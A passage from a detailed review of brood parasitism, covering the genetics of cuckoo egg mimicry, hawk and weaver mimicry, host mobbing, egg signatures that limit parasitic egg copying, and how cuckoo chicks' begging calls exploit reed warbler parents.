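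The main evidence that host inspection drives this matching is Davies and Brooke's comparison across Europe, which found that hosts that reject odd eggs receive reasonably good copies. Hiroyoshi Higuchi found a similar pattern in Japan. The dunnock is the exception, because it accepts unmatched eggs. It is one of the cuckoo's favourite hosts in Britain, and cuckoos parasitise it about as often as hosts that reject eggs, so regular use of a host does not by itself produce a match. A cuckoo with a bluer egg would gain nothing at a dunnock's nest, because the brown ones already survive.

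The comparison is a correlation, so the causation could in principle run the other way, with hosts becoming choosy in response to the kind of egg they receive. In that case, hosts that receive the worst copies should reject the most, because a badly matched egg is the easiest to pick out and rejecting it carries the least risk of a mistake. But dunnocks, which receive the worst copies, reject the least.

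### How a daughter inherits her mother's egg type

Females of different gentes may mate with the same male. Hiroshi Nakamura, cited by Davies, observed individual males in Japan mating with females that specialised on different hosts. If both parents influenced egg colour equally, a daughter might lay an egg that matched those of neither line's host.

In the 1930s, biologists proposed that the relevant genes pass only through females. Female birds have a Z and a W sex chromosome and males have two Zs, so a mother passes her W only to her daughters. She also passes on her mitochondria, which release energy in cells and carry a little DNA of their own. By the time Davies reviewed the subject in 1999, geneticists had looked for differences between gentes and found none.

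*Ancient origin and maternal inheritance of blue cuckoo eggs* (2016) provided the first clear evidence that common cuckoos inherit blue egg colour through the maternal line. Females that lay blue eggs belong to a maternal line about 2.6 million years old, identifiable from both mitochondrial and W-chromosome DNA. They are indistinguishable from other common cuckoos in the DNA inherited from both parents.

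Merondun, Fossøy and colleagues, in *Genomic architecture of egg mimicry and its consequences for speciation* (2025), extended this to 15 egg types, using the genomes of 298 common cuckoos and 50 oriental cuckoos, a closely related eastern species. In the common cuckoo, egg background colour depended mainly on the maternal line, while genes from both parents had more influence on the markings. The oriental cuckoos all laid whitish-green eggs that differed only in pattern, and the researchers found no inheritance through the maternal line in this species, according to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Intelligence's *Cuckoos* (2025).

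How these genes change the colour is less certain. The researchers found repeated mutations in mitochondrial DNA and, on the W chromosome, a gene that had moved there long ago from an ordinary chromosome. The gene helps to assemble part of the mitochondria's energy-releasing machinery, and cells make eggshell pigments through a chemical pathway that involves mitochondria, so the gene may affect colour this way. But the W chromosome does not exchange DNA with any partner, and mothers pass it to daughters together with their mitochondria. Because genetic differences in the two are inherited together, it is hard to tell which ones affect colour.

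Maternal inheritance protects a good match but makes a new one harder to evolve, because a female cannot inherit a better background colour from her father and her line depends more on new mutations. Dunnocks do not reject cuckoo eggs, so the cuckoos that use them in Britain are under no pressure to lay matching blue eggs. If dunnocks began rejecting poorly matched eggs, a match might still not appear quickly. Some common cuckoos lay blue eggs, but the line that uses dunnocks in Britain may never have had the necessary mutation.

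Cuckoo finches in Africa also inherit their egg mimicry from their mothers, according to the University of Cambridge's *Scientists crack egg forging evolutionary puzzle*. Maternal inheritance of egg mimicry has therefore evolved in at least two groups of parasites that are not closely related.

It also helps to explain why the common cuckoo has remained one species. Females can mate with males from any host without spoiling the mimicry of their daughters' eggs, so the gentes keep exchanging most of their genes. Go and colleagues found almost no genetic structure across mainland South Korea in a study of 364 cuckoos from 16 places in the country. The clearest difference was between the mainland and Jeju Island, which could reflect isolation by sea as much as the change of host. Most mainland cuckoos also use the same host, which limits what the study can show about specialisation. In Australian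 bronze-cuckoos, whose hosts reject chicks, both male and female chicks have to resemble the host's, so a chromosome that only females carry cannot produce this mimicry on its own. *Coevolution with hosts underpins speciation* (2024) links mimicry of different hosts' chicks to genetic divergence, even where the cuckoos live side by side.

A female that inherits the right egg type must still lay in the right nest, and how she chooses a host remains unclear. She may return to the area where she hatched, settle in the kind of habitat where she grew up, or learn to recognise her foster parents' species. Brooke and Davies tested captive cuckoos for this last kind of learning and found no sign of it. Relatedness among the 364 Korean cuckoos did not follow distance, habitat or the predicted distribution of meadow buntings. But 331 of those birds were males, and the genetic markers were inherited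 from both parents, so the result is weak evidence of how females choose.

### Eggs hidden from other cuckoos

Rival cuckoos may also influence how a cuckoo egg looks, because they too can remove it. Some Australian bronze-cuckoos lay dark eggs that look nothing like the host's but are hard to see in a dim, domed nest. The dark colour could have evolved to hide the egg from the host or from the next cuckoo.

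Rosalyn Gloag and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities in *Cryptic cuckoo eggs hide from competing cuckoos* (2014). They added eggs painted either dark or light to the nests of large-billed gerygones, small Australian songbirds that raise the little bronze-cuckoo. The gerygones rarely rejected either kind. But cuckoos that came to lay were about five times more likely to remove a conspicuous light egg than a hidden dark one, according to Wang, Zhang and colleagues. Rival cuckoos therefore select for dark eggs much more strongly than the hosts do.

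Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried a similar test with common cuckoos at Zhalong, where their hosts build open nests. They tied old Oriental reed warbler nests, each holding two black and two white clay eggs, about a metre from active ones. Cuckoos readily laid in the decoys and left the real nests beside them alone, which suggests that cuckoos themselves choose nests using cues that people can fake. When the decoy had a black lining, cuckoos removed a white egg from nine nests, a black egg from three and no egg from four. When it had a white lining, they removed a white egg from ten nests, a black egg from four and no egg from four.

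Wang and colleagues conclude that cuckoos take the more conspicuous eggs, but the results support this only weakly. If cuckoos chose between black and white eggs at random, a split at least as uneven as nine to three would occur about 15% of the time. In the white nests, both kinds of egg stood out about equally from the lining, yet cuckoos again took more white ones. Together, the two sets of nests suggest that cuckoos preferred white eggs, perhaps because these were closer in colour to the warblers' own, which are white with brown spots.

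Other evidence from common cuckoos also suggests that rivals play only a small role in egg mimicry. Davies reported that cuckoos visiting a nest that already held a real cuckoo egg showed no significant tendency to pick it out. When the nest held a model egg instead, they tended to remove it if it matched the clutch but not if it stood out, which is the reverse of what the rival explanation predicts. Šulc and colleagues likewise found that females were not choosy about which egg they removed. They suggest that cuckoo and host eggs may look too similar for a cuckoo to tell apart in a few seconds, so mimicry could still give some protection from rivals. But jacobin cuckoos in India and great spotted cuckoos in Europe also lay well-matched eggs, and neither removes an egg when it lays, so hosts are the likelier cause of the match in those species.

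### Resembling a hawk

The common cuckoo has a barred breast, yellow eyes and a flight pattern like those of the Eurasian sparrowhawk, which eats small birds. *The Evolution of Predator Resemblance in Avian Brood Parasites* (York, 2021) reviews evidence that parasitic cuckoos are more likely to resemble birds of prey than cuckoos that raise their own young, and that the resemblance arose after parasitism did. The resemblance could make a host flee and leave the nest unguarded, or deter the host from attacking. It could also make the host watch for danger and inspect its eggs less.

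Justin Welbergen and Davies hid the barring on model cuckoos to test whether it matters. Reed warblers mobbed the models more aggressively when the bars were hidden. (Mobbing means harassing an enemy with alarm calls, close approaches and sometimes strikes.) Barred plumage also kept tits from approaching. Cuckoos do not parasitise tits, so the tits presumably feared a hawk. The disguise is far from perfect, since reed warblers mobbed cuckoos three times as intensely as they mobbed sparrowhawks.

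Hawk mimicry also works poorly against a host that attacks hawks. Fork-tailed drongos, which raise the African cuckoo's chicks, will dive at an eagle roughly sixty times their weight. *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* (2023) reports that looking like a hawk did not protect the cuckoo in an experiment at 93 drongo nests in Zambia, which used models of the cuckoo, a small sparrowhawk and a harmless dove, all about the same size.

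York hesitates to call the plumage mimicry because a hawk's bars are camouflage, not a signal to its prey. She prefers the term "adaptive resemblance". Under the broader definition given earlier, the plumage does count as mimicry.

### The female cuckoo's call

After laying in secrecy, a female cuckoo often gives a loud, chuckling call as she leaves. York and Davies suspected the call sounded enough like a sparrowhawk to distract the host. In their 2017 experiment, described by BirdGuides, they played reed warblers the recorded calls of a female cuckoo, a male cuckoo, a sparrowhawk and a collared dove. The warblers became equally vigilant after the female cuckoo and sparrowhawk calls, but ignored the male cuckoo and the dove. Tits also became more vigilant after the female cuckoo's call, which again suggests they feared a hawk.

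The call also affected how the warblers defended their eggs. York reports that reed warblers rejected fewer foreign eggs after hearing it, and in another study great reed warblers were less inclined to mob. A host watching for a hawk may inspect its clutch less thoroughly or have less time to deal with a foreign egg it has noticed.

Experiments in China are harder to explain in this way. In *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior* (2022), Oriental reed warblers left the nest when they heard the female's call. They might have been fleeing what they took for a hawk, but they might equally have recognised a cuckoo and gone out to attack it or lead it away. Yan and Liang (2025), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Are More Effective at Attracting Breeding Male Cuckoos*, ran 90 playback trials with calls of female and male common cuckoos and of male Himalayan cuckoos. Common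 cuckoo calls of both sexes attracted hosts, including Oriental reed warblers, while the Himalayan cuckoo's call attracted no birds. Approaching the call makes more sense if the hosts recognised a cuckoo, because approaching a hawk would be risky.

York suggests that hosts may learn to tell the call from a hawk's where cuckoos are common, which could explain some of the difference. The hawk explanation is better supported for European reed warblers than for hosts in China, at least until someone compares the same calls, including a hawk's, at nests in both regions.

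### Resembling a harmless neighbour

The female cuckoo finch has the opposite disguise. She is streaky brown and closely resembles the females of several weavers, common African seed-eaters that pose no danger to other birds' nests. Biologists call a dangerous animal's resemblance to a harmless one aggressive mimicry. Feeney, Troscianko and colleagues (2015), in *Evidence for aggressive mimicry in an adult brood parasitic bird*, tested whether the cuckoo finch's likeness to weavers evolved to deceive hosts.

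The first test used museum skins. Shared ancestry would make the female cuckoo finch look most like her closest relatives, the whydahs and indigobirds, while living in the same grassland would make her, her relatives and the weavers all look alike. A model of bird vision showed that her colours and markings were closer to the weavers' than to her relatives'. This favours mimicry, although the comparison covered only four weaver species and three relatives.

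The researchers then placed preserved birds 1.5 metres from the nests of tawny-flanked prinias, the cuckoo finch's main host in Zambia. Each of 15 pairs saw a male and a female cuckoo finch, and a male and a female southern red bishop, one of the weavers. The prinias mobbed and called at the two females equally, and much more than at either male. They apparently confused the females of the two species and treated both as enemies.

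A further experiment tested whether the confusion affected egg rejection. At each of 51 other nests, researchers showed the prinias one preserved bird, then replaced one of the prinias' eggs with an egg from another prinia. About 58% of pairs rejected the foreign egg after seeing a female cuckoo finch and 63% after a female bishop, compared with 39% after a male bishop. Two of the 16 pairs shown a female bishop threw out one of their own eggs instead of the foreign one, so a harmless visitor can lead prinias to lose part of their clutch.

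Looking like a bishop did not protect cuckoo finches at these nests, because the prinias attacked anything that looked like either bird. Most such birds are harmless, since weavers such as bishops are far more common than cuckoo finches. But cuckoo finches try to parasitise at least 19% of prinia nests at this site, and a brown female close to the nest is more likely to be a parasite than one elsewhere. Where parasitism is rarer, attacking every such bird should do prinias more harm than good, so the disguise may work better. It may also help a cuckoo finch watch nests from farther away in open grassland. Nobody has yet shown either benefit, so the evidence for mimicry is mostly the plumage and the prinias' failure to distinguish the two females.

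### Mobbing, learning and alarm calls

Attacking the adult parasite is a host's best chance to avoid nearly all the harm of parasitism. Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore cite several studies in which mobbing stopped parasites from laying, and others in which large colonies or cooperative groups suffered less parasitism. Some hosts block access by sitting on the nest.

Mockingbirds in South America mob shiny cowbirds during about 80% of laying visits, often brutally, but the cowbirds put up with it until they have laid. The mobbing can still reduce the number of host eggs that the cowbird destroys. Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore argue that parasites whose chicks evict the host's young cannot rely on laying by force. A host that knows it has a cuckoo egg does better to abandon the nest and start again, whereas a cowbird's host has more reason to stay because it has some chance of raising its own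 young.

Reed warblers attack cuckoos near the nest but keep their distance from hawks. They stop attacking cuckoos once their young have left the nest, when cuckoos are no longer a threat. They also mob less where there are fewer cuckoos. *Reed warbler hosts fine-tune their defenses to track three decades of cuckoo decline* (Thorogood and Davies, 2013) found that mobbing at Wicken Fen declined along with egg rejection as parasitism fell to 1% of nests in 2012.

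Hosts can learn whom to attack by watching their neighbours. Reed warblers mob a cuckoo more after seeing other warblers do it, and this learning can be specific to the cuckoo's colour. Female common cuckoos are either grey, like the males, or rufous (reddish-brown). When warblers learn that grey birds are cuckoos and not hawks, rufous females gain an advantage while they are rare. For *Evolution and genetic architecture of sex-limited polymorphism in cuckoos* (2024), Merondun, Marques and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 14 grey and 8 rufous females from one Hungarian site and traced the colour difference to maternally inherited DNA, as with egg colour. The rarer colour may also protect females from harassment by male cuckoos, so hosts may not be the only reason both colours persist.

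The superb fairy-wren of Australia has particular reason to keep cuckoos away, because it does not reject their eggs. *Learned recognition of brood parasitic cuckoos in the superb fairy-wren Malurus cyaneus* (Langmore, Feeney and colleagues, 2012) reports how fairy-wrens at four sites around Canberra responded to a freeze-dried bronze-cuckoo and a harmless honeyeater. The birds mobbed the cuckoo intensely where parasitism was common, but paid it little more attention than the honeyeater where parasitism was rare. The sites were within a few kilometres of one another, close enough for birds to interbreed, so local genetic differences are an unlikely explanation. The sites with little parasitism were also landscaped and busier with people, but experience seems to matter more than the surroundings, because individuals that had met cuckoos before mobbed the specimen even at sites with no cuckoos.

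During these attacks the fairy-wrens gave a distinctive whining call, which seems to bring other group members to help. Some other hosts also have an alarm call only for brood parasites, some give a more urgent version of their general alarm, and some respond to a parasite as they would to any other threat to the nest.

The alarm calls a host uses to drive off one cuckoo can also attract others, and may show them where to lay. *Host alarm calls attract the unwanted attention* (2019) describes 51 trials in which researchers used recorded alarm calls and a 3D-printed cuckoo to make great reed warblers mob at their nests. Female cuckoos turned up in 14 trials and males in at least 30, and both responded more strongly during the two minutes of alarm than in the two minutes before. Most flew closer to the mobbing warblers.

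## How variation between host eggs defeats copying

A cuckoo that survives the mobbing and lays an egg matching the host species' average can still fail, because her egg has to resemble the clutch of the particular female whose nest she chose. Copying would work well in any nest if all females of the host species laid the same kind of egg, but when each female lays a different kind, the copy can look wrong in most nests.

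Biologists call an egg's colour and pattern a signature when they stay consistent within one female's clutch but differ between females. Charles Swynnerton, who studied egg rejection in south-eastern Africa over a century ago, proposed that this variety makes it harder for parasites to lay an acceptable egg. Variety can build up because few parasites copy a rare egg type, so females that lay it lose fewer broods and the type spreads. Once it is common, parasites with a matching egg do better, and selection favours another rare type.

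Parasitic eggs can match the host population perfectly and still be rejected most of the time if females' eggs differ enough from one another. Suppose eggs vary in one feature. A female's own eggs vary around her average with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and she rejects any egg more than 2 units from that average, including about 5% of her own. If all females had the same average and parasitic eggs followed the same distribution, she would accept about 95% of the parasitic eggs. Now suppose the averages of different females vary with a standard deviation of 3, and the parasites vary in exactly the same way. The parasites still match the population perfectly, but a female accepts only about 35% of their eggs, while still rejecting only about 5% of her own.

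### Consistency and distinctiveness

Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*, separate the two properties that make an egg signature effective. Consistency is how alike the eggs within a clutch are. It reduces false acceptance, because a foreign egg stands out more, and false rejection, because the host's own eggs seldom look odd. Distinctiveness is how much clutches differ between females. It reduces false acceptance, because a parasitic egg is less likely to resemble a given female's eggs. Distinctiveness would not help a female whose own eggs varied as much as those of the whole population.

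Caves and her team measured 1,942 eggs from 25 species of African warblers and weavers, all collected in southern Zambia. Species with more distinctive eggs tended to have less consistent clutches, although parasitised species might be expected to have both properties. The team suggests that either defence weakens selection for the other. If a parasite's egg rarely comes close to matching, a host gains little from laying a more uniform clutch. They also suggest that the two properties are hard to produce together, because consistency requires a process that gives the same result every time, while distinctiveness may depend on some randomness in how the shell gets its colour and markings.

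To test these ideas, the researchers separated two things that can make eggs distinctive, wide variation in each feature and unpredictable combinations of features. If blue eggs always had large spots, a parasite whose eggs matched in colour would also match in spot size, but if colour and spot size vary independently, it has to match each separately. Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, had already found that egg features combine less predictably in host species than in other species.

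Species whose egg features varied widely had less consistent clutches whether or not parasites used them, which suggests a constraint on how birds make eggs. Species whose egg features combined unpredictably also had less consistent clutches, but only among hosts, as expected if one defence weakens selection for the other. This difference between hosts and other species was no longer significant when the researchers removed two outlying species, or when they counted as hosts the species that parasites use elsewhere in Africa.

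Parasites can apparently maintain both distinctiveness and consistency in the eggs of the same host species, despite the conflict between the two. Caves and colleagues cite two studies of hosts that people had introduced to places without their usual parasites. Over 100 to 200 years, the hosts' eggs became both less distinctive and less consistent.

An egg signature protects a host only if the host uses it to reject foreign eggs. *A machine learning approach to facilitate parasitic egg identification* confirms that a barn swallow's eggs resemble one another more than they resemble other females' eggs. Yet in earlier experiments, swallows did not reject eggs from other swallows.

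### Near-perfect copies in drongo nests

The fork-tailed drongo is a severe test of signatures, because its specialist parasite, the African cuckoo, copies its eggs so well. Drongo eggs range from white to reddish-brown and may be plain, speckled or blotched. The cuckoo lays eggs in the same range of colours and patterns. Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *When perfection isn't enough*, compared the eggs of the two species in southern Zambia and then tested how well drongos tell eggs apart.

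According to a model of bird vision, a drongo could not see any difference between the average background colours of cuckoo and drongo eggs. Only one of the four pattern measures the researchers compared differed significantly, probably because more of the cuckoos laid blotched eggs. A statistical classifier that sorted eggs by species got 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The same kind of classifier correctly identified 87% of cuckoo finch eggs and 73% of prinia eggs. The researchers occasionally overlooked a cuckoo egg until it hatched.

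At 114 nests, Lund and colleagues replaced one of the drongos' eggs with an egg from another drongo, choosing a similar one where they could. Within four days, the drongos rejected 76 of these eggs and kept 38. In six trials, the drongos threw out one of their own eggs, either instead of the foreign egg or along with it.

The combined difference across five measures of pattern predicted rejection best. It did slightly better than a model that used separate features, and adding background colour did not help. This makes sense if no single feature reliably distinguishes cuckoo eggs from drongo eggs. A drongo then does best to respond to whatever differs in its own nest, which may be the number of markings in one nest and their contrast in another.

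The researchers used this result to predict how often drongos would reject real cuckoo eggs. They paired a random cuckoo egg with a random drongo egg 1,000 times and calculated the chance of rejection from the difference in pattern. The average predicted chance was 93.7%. To find out how much of this was due to signatures, they calculated the chance again as if all drongos laid the average drongo egg and all cuckoos laid the average cuckoo egg. It fell to 35.9%.

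The first figure implies that if a female African cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year, drongos would accept 1.26 of them. Only about 20% of drongo nests at the site survive to produce fledglings, so she would raise about 0.25 young a year. By the same method, a common cuckoo would raise 5.4. Even if an African cuckoo lives for eight or nine years, she would produce only about two fledglings. Both would have to survive and breed just to replace her and her mate, so this would not sustain a population, as the University of Cambridge's *Cracking the great cuckoo cover-up* points out. Yet the African cuckoo remains common in much of Africa.

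Lund and colleagues offer two possible answers. African cuckoos may have evolved to breed over many years, so that a female needs little success in any one of them. But the estimate of two fledglings already assumes a fairly long life. If one fledgling in five survived to breed, a female would need ten fledglings to replace herself and her mate, which would take 40 seasons at this rate. Their second answer is more plausible. Drongos at this site may be unusually good at rejecting eggs, and cuckoos may keep arriving from places where drongos are worse at it. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing drongos across the cuckoo's range.

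The predicted rejection rate of 93.7% may also be too high. It rests on only 28 cuckoo eggs and on a model that explains about 30% of the variation in rejection. The researchers found cuckoo eggs in 17% of the 196 drongo nests they checked, which is surprisingly many if drongos quickly remove nearly all of them. If drongos rejected 75% of cuckoo eggs, a female cuckoo would raise about one fledgling a year, four times as many as at 93.7%. The contrast between 93.7% and 35.9% is more reliable than either number, because both come from the same model and the same eggs.

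### Which differences prinias use

Cuckoo finches copy prinia eggs less exactly, so some features are useful for telling the two apart in most nests. In a 2010 study, Claire Spottiswoode and Martin Stevens tested whether prinias rely on those features. They put a prinia egg from another nest into each of 125 prinia nests, and the owners rejected 63 of these eggs.

In *How to evade a coevolving brood parasite*, differences in colour and in three features of pattern predicted whether hosts rejected an egg. Colour accounted for 38% of the variation the model explained. The rest came from the size of the markings, how far one size dominated, and how evenly the markings were spread over the egg. Real cuckoo finch eggs have larger markings on average than prinia eggs, and their markings are more uniform in size and more concentrated at one end. The eggs also differ in one component of colour, the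 amount of ultraviolet they reflect relative to other wavelengths.

Prinias therefore seem to use the most informative features, with one exception. Their eggs often have fine scribbles that cuckoo finch eggs never have, but the University of Cambridge reports that prinias do not seem to use the scribbles. All the foreign eggs in these trials came from other prinias, so the trials could not show directly how a prinia responds to a cuckoo finch egg.

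Spottiswoode and Stevens later compared prinias with two related hosts to see whether variable eggs can make up for crude discrimination. They combined ten measures of colour and pattern into a single distance between any two eggs. In the table, variation is the average distance between eggs of different females. The rejection distance is the lower quartile of the distances between rejected eggs and the host's own, so only a quarter of rejected eggs were closer to the host's own than this.

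| Host | Variation between females | Rejection distance | Predicted rejection of real parasitic eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 0.65 | 0.47 | 49% |
| Rattling cisticola | 0.46 | 0.37 | Not parasitised at this site |
| Red-faced cisticola | 0.38 | 0.28 | 52% |

Prinias lay the most varied eggs and tolerate the largest differences between their own eggs and a foreign one. Red-faced cisticolas, whose eggs vary least, tolerate only the smallest differences, but the two species reject about the same share of their parasites' eggs. The rattling cisticola may be a former host that has defeated its parasite.

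The comparison may be biased because a species whose eggs vary less gives researchers fewer very different eggs to use in trials, which alone could make its rejection distance smaller. Spottiswoode and Stevens tried to avoid this by giving all three hosts well-matched eggs. The estimate for red-faced cisticolas also depends on only seven real cuckoo finch eggs.

### Distinct egg types in the zitting cisticola

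Prinia eggs vary continuously, but those of the zitting cisticola, another small warbler that cuckoo finches parasitise in Zambia, fall into separate types. In *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this difference affects how many mistakes a host makes.

The researchers ran 355 trials with four host species between 2018 and 2023. In each, they replaced one of the host's eggs with an egg from another female of the same species and checked the nest for four days. They then worked out which differences between the foreign egg and the clutch predicted rejection, and tested whether each of those features varied continuously or fell into separate clusters.

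| Host | Trials | Features that predicted rejection | How the features vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zitting cisticola | 90 | Background colour, darkness of markings, size of markings | Two distinct forms of each |
| Croaking cisticola | 50 | Background colour, area covered by markings, darkness of markings | Two forms of colour, the others continuous |
| Tawny-flanked prinia | 157 | Background colour, area covered by markings, spread of markings | Continuous |
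| Red-faced cisticola | 58 | Darkness of markings, number of distinct pattern details | Continuous |

The difference between continuous and distinct variation is less clear than the table makes it look. The test for separate clusters came close to significance for prinia colour (p = 0.06) and for the number of pattern details in red-faced cisticolas (p = 0.09). The spread of markings was only a weak predictor in prinias (p = 0.11).

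Zitting cisticola eggs are blue or white, and their markings are small speckles or large blotches, either pale or dark. No female lays eggs with dark blotches, which leaves six types. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 foreign eggs that differed from their own in at least one of the three features, and kept 35 of the 38 that matched in all three. Together the three features explained 70% of the variation in rejection, compared with 36% for the best model in prinias and 34% in red-faced cisticolas.

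Zitting cisticolas also made fewer errors of both kinds. They accepted 40% of the foreign eggs, while the other three species accepted about half. This understates the difference, because 42% of the foreign eggs happened to be of the host's own type, compared with the one in six expected if the types were equally common and the pairing random. To correct for this, Dixit and colleagues used each species' rejection model to predict the outcome of 1,000 random pairings of a clutch with another female's egg. The predicted rate of false acceptance was 15.4% for zitting cisticolas and more than 35% for each of the other species. With real cuckoo finch eggs instead, the rates were 15.2% for zitting cisticolas and 34.7% for prinias.

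False rejection was rare too. Zitting cisticolas threw out one of their own eggs in only one of the 90 trials, the lowest rate of the four species. The models predicted 11%, slightly below their estimate for croaking cisticolas and well below those for the other two species. Hosts may recognise their own eggs by features that nobody measured, or a foreign egg may distract them from a slightly odd one of their own. Either way, the models overestimate false rejection, so the field counts are better evidence of its frequency.

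Zitting cisticolas make fewer of both errors than the other species. Dixit and colleagues argue that a difference in discrimination is unlikely to explain this, because moving an acceptance threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Their argument rules out greater strictness, but not sharper perception or a more accurate template, either of which could reduce both errors. The comparison covers only four species, and only one has egg features that all form distinct types, so it cannot show that the types caused the low error rates. The close fit between egg type and rejection in zitting cisticolas is better evidence, because it shows how the types could lower error rates.

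### Why distinct types reduce both errors

Dixit and colleagues used simulations to distinguish between two possible mechanisms. They created host populations in which egg appearance varied around either one peak or two, with the same overall variance. Each nest held three host eggs, half the nests received a parasitic egg, and the parasites' eggs varied in the same way as the hosts'.

In the first set of simulations, hosts rejected any egg that differed from their own type by more than a fixed threshold. With a single peak, hosts accepted more parasitic eggs each time the threshold increased. With two peaks, hosts could raise the threshold from low to intermediate and accept few additional parasitic eggs, because few eggs lie between the peaks. False acceptance rose sharply only when the threshold was wide enough to reach the second peak. At intermediate thresholds, hosts in the two-peak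 population therefore accepted fewer parasitic eggs than those in the single-peak population, while false rejection was the same in both.

In the second set, hosts with two egg types ignored small differences and judged only whether an egg was of their own type. Such a host never rejects its own eggs, because they all belong to one type, and it errs only when it accepts a parasitic egg that happens to match.

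The rate of that mistake is easy to calculate. Suppose there are *n* equally common types among both hosts and parasites, and that parasites lay at random. Whatever type a host lays, the chance that a parasitic egg matches it is 1/*n*. If a proportion *P* of nests receives a parasitic egg, the share of all nests in which the host makes a false acceptance is:

*P* × 1/*n* = *P*/*n*

With *P* = 0.5 and *n* = 2, this gives 0.25, so a quarter of all nests end up with an accepted parasitic egg. With six types, as in the zitting cisticola, it gives about 0.083, or one nest in twelve. The chance that a given parasitic egg is accepted falls from 50% to about 17%, close to the 15% that the rejection models predict for zitting cisticolas.

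The number of egg types depends on how features combine. Three independent features with two forms each give eight types, but only two if the features always vary together. Each additional type helps the host less than the one before. In this example, going from two types to six saves a sixth of all nests, while going from six to twelve saves only one in 24.

The defence is weaker if some egg types are more common than others and parasites lay the types in the same proportions as hosts. The chance of a match is then the sum of the squared frequencies of the types. If half the females laid one type and the other five types made up 10% each, the chance would be 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 30%, compared with 17% for six equally common types. The six types of zitting cisticola egg are roughly but not exactly equal in frequency.

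The second set of simulations probably exaggerates the advantage of distinct types. Hosts in the two-type population laid perfectly uniform clutches, while hosts in the continuous population laid eggs that varied as much within a clutch as the average egg varied between females. A host that perceives only types would ignore small differences within its clutch, but real hosts with continuous signatures lay more consistent eggs than the simulated ones. The first set does not have this problem, because clutches varied equally in both populations.

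### Parasites that choose a matching nest

All these calculations assume that parasites lay without regard to the host's egg type, as cuckoo finches and African cuckoos seem to do. A parasite that looked for matching clutches could undo much of the benefit of signatures.

Zhang, Santema and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence that cuckoos choose host nests following an egg matching strategy*, tested whether cuckoos choose nests with eggs like their own. They studied Daurian redstarts, whose eggs are either blue or pink. Common cuckoos in the area lay pale blue eggs, which look more like the blue type. The researchers placed two dummy nests, one with blue eggs and one with pink, next to each of 134 active redstart nests. Cuckoos laid in 22 of these groups of three, choosing a nest with blue eggs in 20. Random choice among the three nests would have given about 12.

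Wang and Liang objected in *Random egg laying in host nests, rather than egg-matching, explains patterns* (2023) that redstarts with pink eggs reject cuckoo eggs more often and faster, so the researchers may have missed some cuckoo eggs in pink clutches. Zhang and colleagues replied in *Differences in the costs and benefits of choosiness may explain variation* (2023) by looking only at the dummy nests, which had no owner to remove an egg. Cuckoos had laid in 11 blue dummy clutches and one pink one. This largely answers the objection for this population, although earlier experiments with dummy clutches near the nests of other hosts found no preference for matching eggs.

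Both sides may be right about different hosts. Zhang and colleagues point out that redstarts nest close together and do not attack cuckoos, so a female cuckoo can inspect several nests before she lays. The local cuckoos also all lay pale blue eggs, so a female could prefer blue clutches without knowing what her own egg looks like. Drongos attack cuckoos fiercely, and African cuckoos lay many types of egg, so a female would have to know her own type and find a matching clutch while drongos attacked her.

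### Whether distinct types can last

Prinias and red-faced cisticolas lack distinct egg types, which is surprising if such types reduce both errors. Dixit and colleagues point out that the distribution of egg types is a property of the population, while selection acts on individual females. A female whose eggs fall between two types may do better than her neighbours, because parasites that copy the common types will seldom match her eggs. If her daughters inherit the intermediate colour, such eggs become more common each generation until variation is continuous. Females with intermediate eggs benefit at first, but the population ends up making more errors.

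Selection for complicated patterns could have the same effect. A complex pattern is harder to copy, but it may depend on many genes with small effects, which tend to produce continuous variation. Distinct types usually come from a few genes with large effects, which could slow the erosion by making intermediate eggs rare. Nobody knows whether the zitting cisticola has kept its six types for this reason or just hasn't lost them yet.

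## How a parasitic chick makes its foster parents feed it

A host that accepts a parasite's egg will usually feed the chick, but may not bring it enough food. A young common cuckoo needs about as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers, and warblers normally bring far less to a single chick. *Cuckoo adaptations* (Davies, 2011) uses "trickery" for the traits that get a parasite past the host's defences and "tuning" for those that secure suitable care after the host accepts it. The common cuckoo's hosts accept any chick they find in the nest, so a young cuckoo's begging is mainly tuning.

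### How reed warblers decide how much food to bring

Reed warbler parents respond to both the total area of open mouths they see and the rate of calling they hear. Kilner, Noble and Davies (1999), in *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication and their exploitation by the common cuckoo*, found that the two cues together indicated the chicks' need more accurately than either did alone.

Parents can judge their brood's need better from gapes and calls together than from either alone. Four open gapes show that four chicks are begging, but not how hungry they are. Fast calling could come from a few very hungry chicks or from a larger number that are less hungry. If the two cues give estimates of need with independent errors of equal variance, averaging them also halves the error variance.

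A parasite can exploit parents that combine two cues, because a lot of one cue can make up for a shortage of the other. Parents could prevent this by responding only to the weaker cue, but they would then underfeed their own chicks whenever one cue fell short by chance, such as when a hungry chick was hidden behind a sibling.

### The begging-call experiments

In 1998 Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether a young cuckoo gets so much food simply because it is big. They replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick of the same mass as a cuckoo. The warblers fed these chicks at about the same rate as they feed one chick of their own, and more slowly than they feed a cuckoo, so size alone does not explain how much food the cuckoo gets.

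The cuckoo chick's calls were a more likely explanation. Each call is much like a reed warbler chick's, but the cuckoo repeats it so quickly that it sounds like several chicks at once.

| Begging birds | Calls per second |
|---|---|
| One reed warbler chick | 0.3 |
| One blackbird or song thrush chick | about 1 |
| A brood of reed warblers | 3.6 |
| One cuckoo chick | 5.6 |

A cuckoo chick calls nearly 19 times as fast as a single warbler chick and about one and a half times as fast as a brood of four. Four warblers calling at the lone chick's rate would produce only 1.2 calls per second, a third of the brood's rate, so each chick evidently calls faster when it has siblings.

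The researchers then placed loudspeakers at nests that held a blackbird or thrush chick and played the begging calls of a cuckoo. Davies reports that the warblers now brought as much food as they bring to a cuckoo, and that recordings of a warbler brood had the same effect. The chick still looked like a blackbird or a thrush, so the parents must have been responding to the sound.

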